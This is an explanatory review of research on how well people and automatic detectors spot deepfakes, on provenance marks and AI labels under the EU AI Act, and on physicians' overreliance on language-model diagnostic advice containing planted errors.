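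Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, found no significant difference in people's brain activity or eye movements between silent videos that were real and ones that were deepfakes. This suggests that people don't notice fakes unconsciously, so there may be no hidden perception for training to bring out. The same measurements did differ for genuine footage of look-alikes, whom participants identified 95% of the time. Familiarity with the person shown did not protect participants against deepfakes. They accepted 27% of all manipulated clips as authentic, and 32% of those showing people they knew well from the media.

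Older research gives a lower average. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found 55.5% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes chance. Accuracy was highest for audio, at 62.1%, but that figure comes from only eight results and has an interval of 38% to 83%, so the average is a poor guide to how well people will detect any one kind of fake. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still images of faces and found a similar 56.1%, which was above chance. The recent speech and video tests used different material, so their higher scores don't mean that people have improved.

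### Why a live call is probably harder

Everyone in these tests knew that some clips were fake and had only to judge them, whereas an employee on the phone is trying to follow what the caller wants.

Fenn, Shintel and colleagues (2011), in *When less is heard than meets the ear*, showed that people pay little attention to a voice during a conversation. The researchers interviewed participants by phone and secretly swapped the interviewer partway through. Jarrett (2011) reports in *Change deafness* that one person in 16 noticed in the first experiment and one in 24 in the second. When the researchers warned another group that the voice might change, 75% noticed, so most people could hear the difference once they listened for it. These were human voices, and the participants had never met either interviewer. People might pay more attention if a colleague's voice sounded wrong, but a good clone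 also sounds more like the original than one stranger sounds like another.

Something similar happens with video. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people five clips of the actor Tom Cruise and then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those whose set included a deepfake, 32.9% said yes. So did 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips. Nobody had mentioned deepfakes to either group. (Warning people in advance had problems of its own, since many then picked out genuine videos.)

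People at work also cannot be as suspicious as the players of a game. In 2026, players called 35.9% of real speech fake. An employee who did that would doubt about seven of every 20 genuine callers, and would soon stop. An employee with the same sensitivity as the players, a d′ of 0.92, who suspected only one genuine caller in 100 would catch about 8% of the fakes. The players caught 71% because they needed much less evidence to call a voice fake.

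A fraudster also has an easier task than fooling listeners in these tests, because the victim has to believe that the voice belongs to a particular person but may never ask whether it is synthetic. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time, but judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Knowing the speaker may not help much. In a study by Barnekow and colleagues, described in a review by Gohsen and colleagues, people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases.

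A real call gives the listener some advantages. It lasts longer than a 15-second clip, the request itself may be odd, and the employee can ask about something only the real executive would know. Even so, most of the known differences suggest that laboratory scores overestimate how well people would do on a real call. None of these experiments put people on a live call with a clone of someone they knew, so the size of the gap is unknown.

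### Automatic detectors on unfamiliar systems

The automatic detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. It did worst on fakes from language models (83.7%) and diffusion models (84.7%), which build speech by gradually removing noise. But the researchers trained it partly on public data, and the game's fakes also came largely from public collections, so it may be less accurate on fakes from a new system.

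In the 2021 game, one detector reached a misleadingly high score of 95% by using the length of the silence at the start and end of each clip, which happened to reveal whether the clip was fake. After Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence, their more advanced detector did about as well as the human players and struggled with fakes from many of the same systems.

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors on ten recent speech systems without retraining them. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector flags real speech as fake at the same rate as it misses fakes. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector's rate was 29%, and four of the eight were at 47% or more. One of those four reached 58% because it tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. The d′ of 0.92 for players of the 2026 game corresponds to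 an equal error rate of about 32%, so the best detector did roughly as well as they did, although on different clips.

The best detector's error rate was 26.7% on unprocessed clips. Compressing the fakes as MP3 files raised it to 48.4%, close to guessing, while adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%. But Sharma and Wang processed only the fake clips, so a detector could have told noisy fakes from clean recordings by the noise alone. The lower error rate is therefore not good evidence that noise helps detection.

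Detectors also misclassify real speech. *AUDDT* (2025) tested one detector on many collections of audio. The detector labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them up. Calling apps often clean up speech too, so a detector might label a real executive's voice on a video call as fake.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) gives two reasons to expect more failures of this kind. First, no training set can cover every combination of speech generator, microphone, room and compression, although more training data helps. Second, as generators improve, real and synthetic speech overlap more, leaving fewer differences for any detector to find, and more training data does not help with this.

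The best results are much better than Sharma and Wang's. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector with a fairly simple design and an equal error rate of 1.5% across 14 public test collections. Its developers attribute this to varied and well-balanced training data. But a detector that does well on existing collections can still fail on fakes from a newer generator. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper presenting a company's own detector, eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on fakes from social media in 14 languages. The best of eight commercial products was right 89% of the time on audio that had circulated online in 2024.

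If fakes were rare, even a detector with a 1.5% error rate would raise mostly false alarms, as with the engine-fire alarm, and staff might start to ignore them.

Müller and Choong suggest that when a detector is unsure about a clip, a person should judge it, since people and machines make partly different mistakes. But the person may just adopt the detector's answer. In a study of deepfake videos by Groh and colleagues, which Müller and colleagues describe, people became more accurate overall when they saw a detector's prediction, but less accurate when that prediction was wrong.

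## Labels and provenance marks on synthetic video

Viewers often cannot spot a deepfake on their own, so lawmakers and technology companies have tried telling them when a video is synthetic. A label is a visible notice, such as the words "AI-generated" beside a video. A provenance mark is signed metadata or a watermark that records how a piece of media was made, and people usually need software to read it. A social media platform that finds the mark in an uploaded file can add a label automatically.

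Labels on synthetic video protect people only if the tool that made the video adds a mark, the mark survives until the platform looks for it, the platform shows a label, and viewers give the video less weight because of the label.

### A false confession with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfakes still influence viewers who have been warned about them. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and preregistered them by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official secretly filmed in a bar, seemed to admit to taking a bribe. One version was genuine footage of an actor, and the other was a deepfake with a different actor's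 face.

The researchers also needed to know what people would think of Carter if they had not heard him confess, so they made a control video by drowning out the incriminating words in the genuine footage with noise from a slot machine. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Zero is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a video they know to be fake.

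The second experiment tried two warnings, a general one that deepfakes exist and a specific one that this video "has been identified and flagged" as a deepfake. The average guilt ratings were:

| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| None, with the confession drowned out (control) | – | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake did as much damage as the genuine confession, raising Carter's rating 2.43 points above the control. The specific warning reduced the gap to 0.91 points, removing about 63% of the effect. The first experiment compared only the specific warning with the control and found a gap of 1.27 points. Participants in that experiment also considered Carter less suitable for public office after watching the deepfake with the warning.

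Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, and 28 of them cited what Carter said or did in the video to justify it. In the second, the 47 people who saw either warning and agreed that the video was fake averaged 0.43, still above the control. But Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they coded answers, so some of these people may have doubted that the confession was fake, which would have given them some reason to suspect Carter.

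The third experiment used British participants and a milder offence. Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Participants who saw the deepfake with a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the genuine video without one. Among the 30 who accepted the warning, the average was 0.67. This experiment had no version with the confession drowned out, so the only baseline for the ratings is the midpoint of the scale.

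Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have answered a question about the story rather than about the evidence, because Carter and Palmer were fictional people in fictional deepfakes. People readily call a film character guilty of a murder they know an actor only pretended to commit. None of the participants' written explanations suggested that they had done so, but the researchers cannot rule it out.

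The screening could also have exaggerated the effect. In the first two experiments, the researchers excluded anyone who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. People who stopped listening once they learned the video was fake would be more likely to fail that question, so the final sample may have left out some of the people the warning worked best on.

The general warning lowered Carter's guilt rating without making people any more likely to think the video was a deepfake, and it also lowered the rating for the genuine video. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may spread distrust of all video. Lewis and colleagues warned one group that at least one of five Tom Cruise clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of the group picked just the fake, and nearly half picked more than one clip.

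### How signed metadata and watermarks work

The main standard for signed metadata comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that its Content Credentials let people find out who created a file, whether they used AI and whether anyone edited it afterwards. For a video from an AI tool, the process has four steps:

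1. The tool writes a short record, for example that an AI model generated the video on a certain date.
2. It calculates a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, then attaches them to the file with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A platform or viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key and looks up whether it trusts the certificate.

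The check fails if someone changes a frame or edits the record to say that a camera filmed the video. But anyone can delete the record. Metadata can also disappear by accident when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file, as Mondaq notes. A screen recording creates a new file without the record.

A valid signature shows that the signer made the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the events in the video happened. If someone points a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the camera will produce a correctly signed recording of it.

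A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it remains when the metadata is removed. In a simple version, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 to each of a million pixels, and the tool makes each pixel one level brighter or darker to match, on a scale of 0 to 255. The change is too small to see. To find the watermark, a detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the average will usually fall within about 0.05 of zero (50 divided by the square root of a million). In a marked picture, the average will be close to 1, about 20 times as far from zero.

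Suppose compression then destroys nine-tenths of the pattern. The average drops to 0.1, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would score that high by chance. A detector set to accept such weak signals would label many genuine pictures AI-generated, while a stricter one would miss the damaged watermark. Commercial systems such as Google's SynthID use trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but they have the same trade-off.

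Watermarks are meant to survive compression, resizing and format changes, but heavy editing or running the video through another AI model can still remove them. A detector must also know which signal to look for. Google has been sharing its technology with other developers, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI among its partners.

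The two methods can support each other. "Durable" Content Credentials add a watermark or a stored fingerprint of the content, so that software can find the signed record even after someone has stripped it from the file. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* singles them out as especially useful.

Neither method helps if the tool adds no mark, and a person running an openly available model on their own computer can usually switch marking off. Both methods are also of little use against the phone calls in the Fideuram fraud, because a call has no file with metadata attached and an ordinary phone does not check the caller's voice for a watermark.

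### Whether platforms show the marks

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms had all promised to label such material, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, or 33%.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

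| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Incompatible formats caused much of the failure. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA record, while Meta used an ordinary metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, seemed to check that field but not C2PA records. LinkedIn did the reverse, so it detected everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked for both but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA record.

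Some platforms also read the marks without telling users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

These were easy cases, since Indicator used well-known tools and wanted the platforms to recognise the results. Someone trying to deceive people would choose a tool that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting.

### What a missing mark proves

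Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos on a platform are AI-generated, and the platform never labels a genuine video as AI-generated. If it labels half of the AI videos, about the share YouTube labelled, 950 videos have no label and 50 of those are AI-generated. An unlabelled video therefore has a 5.3% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 10% for a video chosen at random. At Instagram's labelling rate, the chance is 8.7%. If all the AI videos come from people who avoid marks, the chance stays at 10%, and the viewer learns nothing from a missing label.

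A valid AI mark is much stronger evidence that a video is synthetic than a missing mark is that it is genuine, because genuine videos rarely have AI marks. However, someone could obtain a valid mark for genuine footage by passing it through an AI editor that changes almost nothing. A missing camera signature is also weak evidence of a fake, since many cameras do not sign their recordings and some platforms discard the signature.

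Partial labelling could make people trust unmarked fakes more. Viewers who often see "AI-generated" on synthetic videos may start to assume that a video without that label is real. Indicator's audits did not measure what viewers believed, but the 5.3% and 8.7% figures suggest that this assumption would be unreliable on most of these platforms.

### The duty to disclose in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the legal duty of disclosure between providers and deployers. Providers, who supply AI systems, must mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers, who use AI systems for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that deployers must add a visible or audible notice even if the provider has already embedded a hidden mark.

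To count as a deepfake under the law, content must resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic to its audience. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) set out how to apply this definition. According to Paul, Weiss, the maker need not intend to deceive anyone, and content that no audience would take as real falls outside the definition. Makers of satire and fiction must still disclose AI content, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

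The deadlines come in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes; providers of new systems must mark output |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems already on the market before August must also mark output |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers must make their watermark detectors work together |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, created the December date. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the package did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

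The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. About half were small or recent companies (European Commission, 2026), but Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. Because no single technique is reliable enough, the code requires providers to use at least two for images, audio and video, such as signed metadata and a watermark. They must also offer a detector, normally for free. Deployers who sign must make labels visible without a click from the moment a viewer first sees the content.

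These rules address several of the weaknesses that Indicator found, especially tools that add no mark or only one kind. They do less about platforms, because Article 50 places duties on those who supply and use AI systems. It does not by itself require a site to display a mark on a video that somebody else made and uploaded. Both of Indicator's audits predate August 2026, so they cannot show whether the law has changed anything.

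### Undisclosed AI in the 2026 midterms

No US federal rule requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising. These laws most often require disclaimers, but they vary, and some states have none. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this uneven regulation for the large number of advertisements without a disclosure.

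Ridout and Franz help run the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. In May 2026, the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported that 48% of the 33 AI advertisements found by then had a disclaimer. By 4 September the list had grown to 164, of which 69% had no disclaimer, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). These counts imply that about 73% of the advertisements added after the May count had no disclaimer.

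The total passed 220 by mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). More than 70% of the AI videos still carried no disclosure, Rogelberg reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

The true share is probably higher. The project found some AI advertisements by searching for disclaimers, and others through news reports or when its staff noticed signs of AI. All three methods could easily have missed a convincing fake with no disclaimer.

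But many of these advertisements would not have fooled anyone. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, notes that some were more obviously fake than others. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a parody showing Donald Trump as a baby. The parody carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice, but it might not count as a deepfake under the EU guidelines.

Other advertisements would be much more likely to count. PolitiFact describes one from a group called Citizens for Sanity, in which a lifelike James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". The 70% figure covers both kinds, along with advertisements that used AI only to enhance real material. It therefore does not show how many advertisements would have broken the European rule, or how many voters mistook a fake for a real event.

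### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people dismiss genuine recordings of themselves as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. The excuse should become more plausible as people hear more about deepfakes, and players of the Fraunhofer listening game already rejected more real speech as fake in 2026 than in 2021.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Their survey experiments presented American adults with real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians. The false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when people had read about the scandal, but it made little difference when they had seen video of it. The experiments took place before lifelike video generators were widely available, so video may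 offer less protection against such claims now.

Clark and Lewandowsky later tested the effect of falsely calling a genuine video fake, although the claim came from a warning and not from the accused. In their second experiment, some participants were warned that Carter's genuine video confession was a deepfake before they watched it. They gave an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 among those who saw it without the warning. The false warning removed about 36% of the genuine video's effect, and the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the third experiment, the same false warning made no reliable difference to whether people believed that Palmer had eaten meat or that the video was fake.

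A politician's denial would probably have less effect than the warning in the second experiment, because viewers know the politician has a motive to lie. The more serious risk is that the accused persuades a platform to falsely label genuine evidence as synthetic. A platform that relies on an AI tool's signed record is less vulnerable to this than one that acts on complaints or a detector's estimate.

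### The case for labels

Even with these limits, a specific warning helps viewers discount a deepfake, which most cannot do unaided. In the Carter experiment, people who had no warning gave the deepfake and the genuine confession almost identical guilt ratings. A one-sentence warning removed more than half of the deepfake's influence, without training viewers to spot flaws such as a badly rendered mouth.

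The technical failures also look fixable. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's tools in the March 2026 audit, so automatic labelling can work when the tool and the platform use the same format. IPTC recommends that AI developers write both kinds of metadata, which would let platforms that read only one kind find the mark.

Signed metadata may be most useful on genuine footage. If a news organisation signs its recordings, viewers can check where they came from, which makes it harder for a politician to dismiss them as deepfakes. This works even if deepfake makers never mark their videos, because only honest sources need to sign.

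Everyday labels are likely to have less effect than the experimental warning. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning before the video and explained in it that deepfakes depict things people never said or did. The label "AI-generated" is vaguer, since a campaign can use AI to illustrate a true claim as well as to invent a speech. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite Wittenberg and colleagues (2025), who found that AI labels reduced belief in online content but barely changed whether people said they would engage with it.

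Because a flagged fake can still damage someone, Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that regulators consider removing or banning malicious deepfakes. Removal would prevent that harm, at least for people who have not yet seen the video. But a platform would still have to identify the fakes correctly, and removing a genuine video by mistake would do more harm than mislabelling it. Two thirds of viewers were still convinced by Carter's genuine confession despite a false label, but none of them would have seen it if it had been removed.

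## Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a diagnosis already knows that the answer comes from AI, so an "AI-generated" label would add nothing. The risk is overreliance, because large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, can produce equally fluent arguments for right and wrong diagnoses, and the doctor has to tell them apart. To measure how often doctors miss errors, researchers have planted some in a model's advice.

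### The trial in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. They describe it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which later appeared in the journal NEJM AI. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

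Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

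For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Any other correct item earned at most 1.

| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
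|---|---|---|---|
| All diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Final diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The scoring probably widened the overall gap. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration, gave 2 points for the best final diagnosis. Raising that to 18 gave more weight to the answer on which the two groups differed most.

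Only half of the recommendations offered to the second group contained errors. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three cases with unaltered advice, they must have lost about 28 points on each flawed one. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who never read the advice could not have been misled by it, so the loss among those who did may have been closer to 40 points per flawed case (28 divided by 0.7).

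Both groups had the same cases, training and access to ChatGPT, so the difference between them measures the effect of the errors separately from any effect of having AI available. Making consultation voluntary also brought the trial closer to ordinary practice. When participants are shown an answer they didn't request, some may follow it because they think the researchers expect them to. In the Pakistan trial, an error could do harm only if a doctor chose to look at the advice and then accepted it. The 14-point difference estimates the effect of a hospital offering its doctors a faulty tool, including those who ignore it.

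Both groups worked with AI, however, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Some of the effect may also not be specific to AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether they thought it came from an AI system or a radiologist.

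### What the training could not do

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduces overreliance, only that considerable overreliance remained after 20 hours of training. Skitka's flight-simulator students also kept following wrong prompts after a warning about this specific mistake, though they followed fewer.

Training may do more to help doctors use correct advice. In another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use language models diagnosed written cases with or without access to one. Those with access scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial of 50 physicians in the United States, which found a gain of only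 two points (76% against 74%) that could have been due to chance.

We can't credit the training with the whole difference, because the Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve and the two trials used different doctors. Even with the course, the Pakistani doctors scored 11.5 points below the model working alone, so they must have rejected or failed to use some of its good advice.

A course can teach doctors that language models make mistakes, and roughly how often. To tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong, they still need medical knowledge, time to check, or some signal about that case.

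### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases, this time with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As before, the advice was optional and contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a nudge, a small change to how information appears that leaves people free to choose.

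The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets. Beside each recommendation, they saw a percentage and a coloured light. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial explains how the researchers set the colour. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light:

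- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 94% average 98%, but the light is only orange.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is an average over all six cases, so it does not show whether the nudge only reduced overreliance or also changed how doctors used correct advice. The average would be roughly the same if doctors gained about 15 points on the flawed cases and nothing on the others, or if they gained 20 on the flawed cases and lost 5 on the others because an orange or red light discouraged them from following correct advice. The trial also tested both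 parts of the nudge together, so the light alone may have caused the whole improvement.

Planted errors probably also make this remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations after it produced them, so another model, or even ChatGPT itself, had a fair chance of detecting the errors. But similar models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. All three might then rate a wrong diagnosis highly, and the doctor would see a reassuring colour beside it. A stronger test would use errors that the models made themselves.

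### Who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, July 2026), Liu and Wu also examined what makes doctors check AI advice. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese research platform to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

Each doctor diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise their answer; otherwise, they moved on to the next case.

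Before starting, three of the groups each read a different statement dividing responsibility between doctors and the AI's developers. One gave the doctor full responsibility, one split it equally, and one made it "dynamic", which meant reminding doctors of their accountability when they and the AI disagreed. These groups also saw a matching prompt before confirming an answer. The control group saw no statement.

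| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made no measurable difference. Liu and Wu assigned responsibility at random, so their experiment is a better test of accountability than the correlation Mosier reported among pilots. Splitting responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, but the difference from the control group could be due to chance.

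The dynamic group gained 12.5 points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240. The accuracy figures combine cases where GPT-5.2 was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show how much of the gain came from less overreliance and how much from better use of correct advice. Doctors in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than those in the control group, a secondary result which suggests that they did not simply become more sceptical.

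The equal group did so at about the same rate, yet ended 22 points below the dynamic group, although the groups had started with similar accuracy. If the results are not a fluke, the dynamic group must have been much better at choosing when to change its mind. A hospital would want that, but the study had only 24 doctors per group. Liu and Wu also describe the prompts without quoting them, so the remedy is hard to copy. A prompt about disagreement also cannot help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

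The gap of 0.040 between doctors' confidence and accuracy cannot plausibly be an average over single cases, because doctors who got 28% of their diagnoses wrong would have needed almost no confidence in nearly all of those answers. The figure makes sense if it compares each doctor's average confidence with their average accuracy, but these can match even if doctors don't know which of their diagnoses are wrong. Asking doctors how sure they feel is a poor safeguard. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of eye specialists' cases by Ong and colleagues, in which clinicians' confidence rose with AI support even when their answer had changed from right to wrong.

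### Answering before seeing the AI

The doctors in Liu and Wu's study, including the control group, had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to stop people from accepting advice quickly and make them think the problem through. Other forms make people wait for the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

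In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice and found that it reduced overreliance more than adding explanations to the AI's recommendations. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants in that study often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The benefit also went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

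The reasoning behind having doctors decide before they see the advice is that advice acts as an anchor. A doctor who sees "abnormal" before listening to a heart may listen for evidence of an abnormality, while one who has already listened and decided can compare the advice with that judgment.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from having people judge heart recordings themselves before seeing an AI's advice. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system that was not a language model. Half saw the advice first, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they made its advice correct for nine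 of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, each question had two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake was an agreement with the AI. Overreliance was therefore 42%. It was 35% among those who saw the advice first and 48% among those who had to answer first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

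The initial answers of the people who answered first did not get significantly less accurate during the experiment. In the last three blocks, participants' answers with the AI were less accurate than those initial answers, so many must have written down the right classification and then changed it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

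People's confidence in their own answers dropped before their trust in the AI did, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure caused this. If so, giving a system's average accuracy, which was half of the nudge in Pakistan, could do harm when the system's performance has since declined. The researchers add that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction because they can compare outputs across many patients.

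The experiment was small, the breakdown was extreme, and many participants had little or no professional experience. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another disappointing result, from a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Committing to an answer first gives people an independent judgment, but no reason to prefer it when the AI disagrees.

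### Loss of skill

Doctors may also become worse at working without AI. This differs from overreliance because it can happen even if the AI is never wrong, and the harm appears when the system is unavailable.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

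If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, doctors working unaided missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors to work with or without AI and no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total after the introduction against 795 before, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

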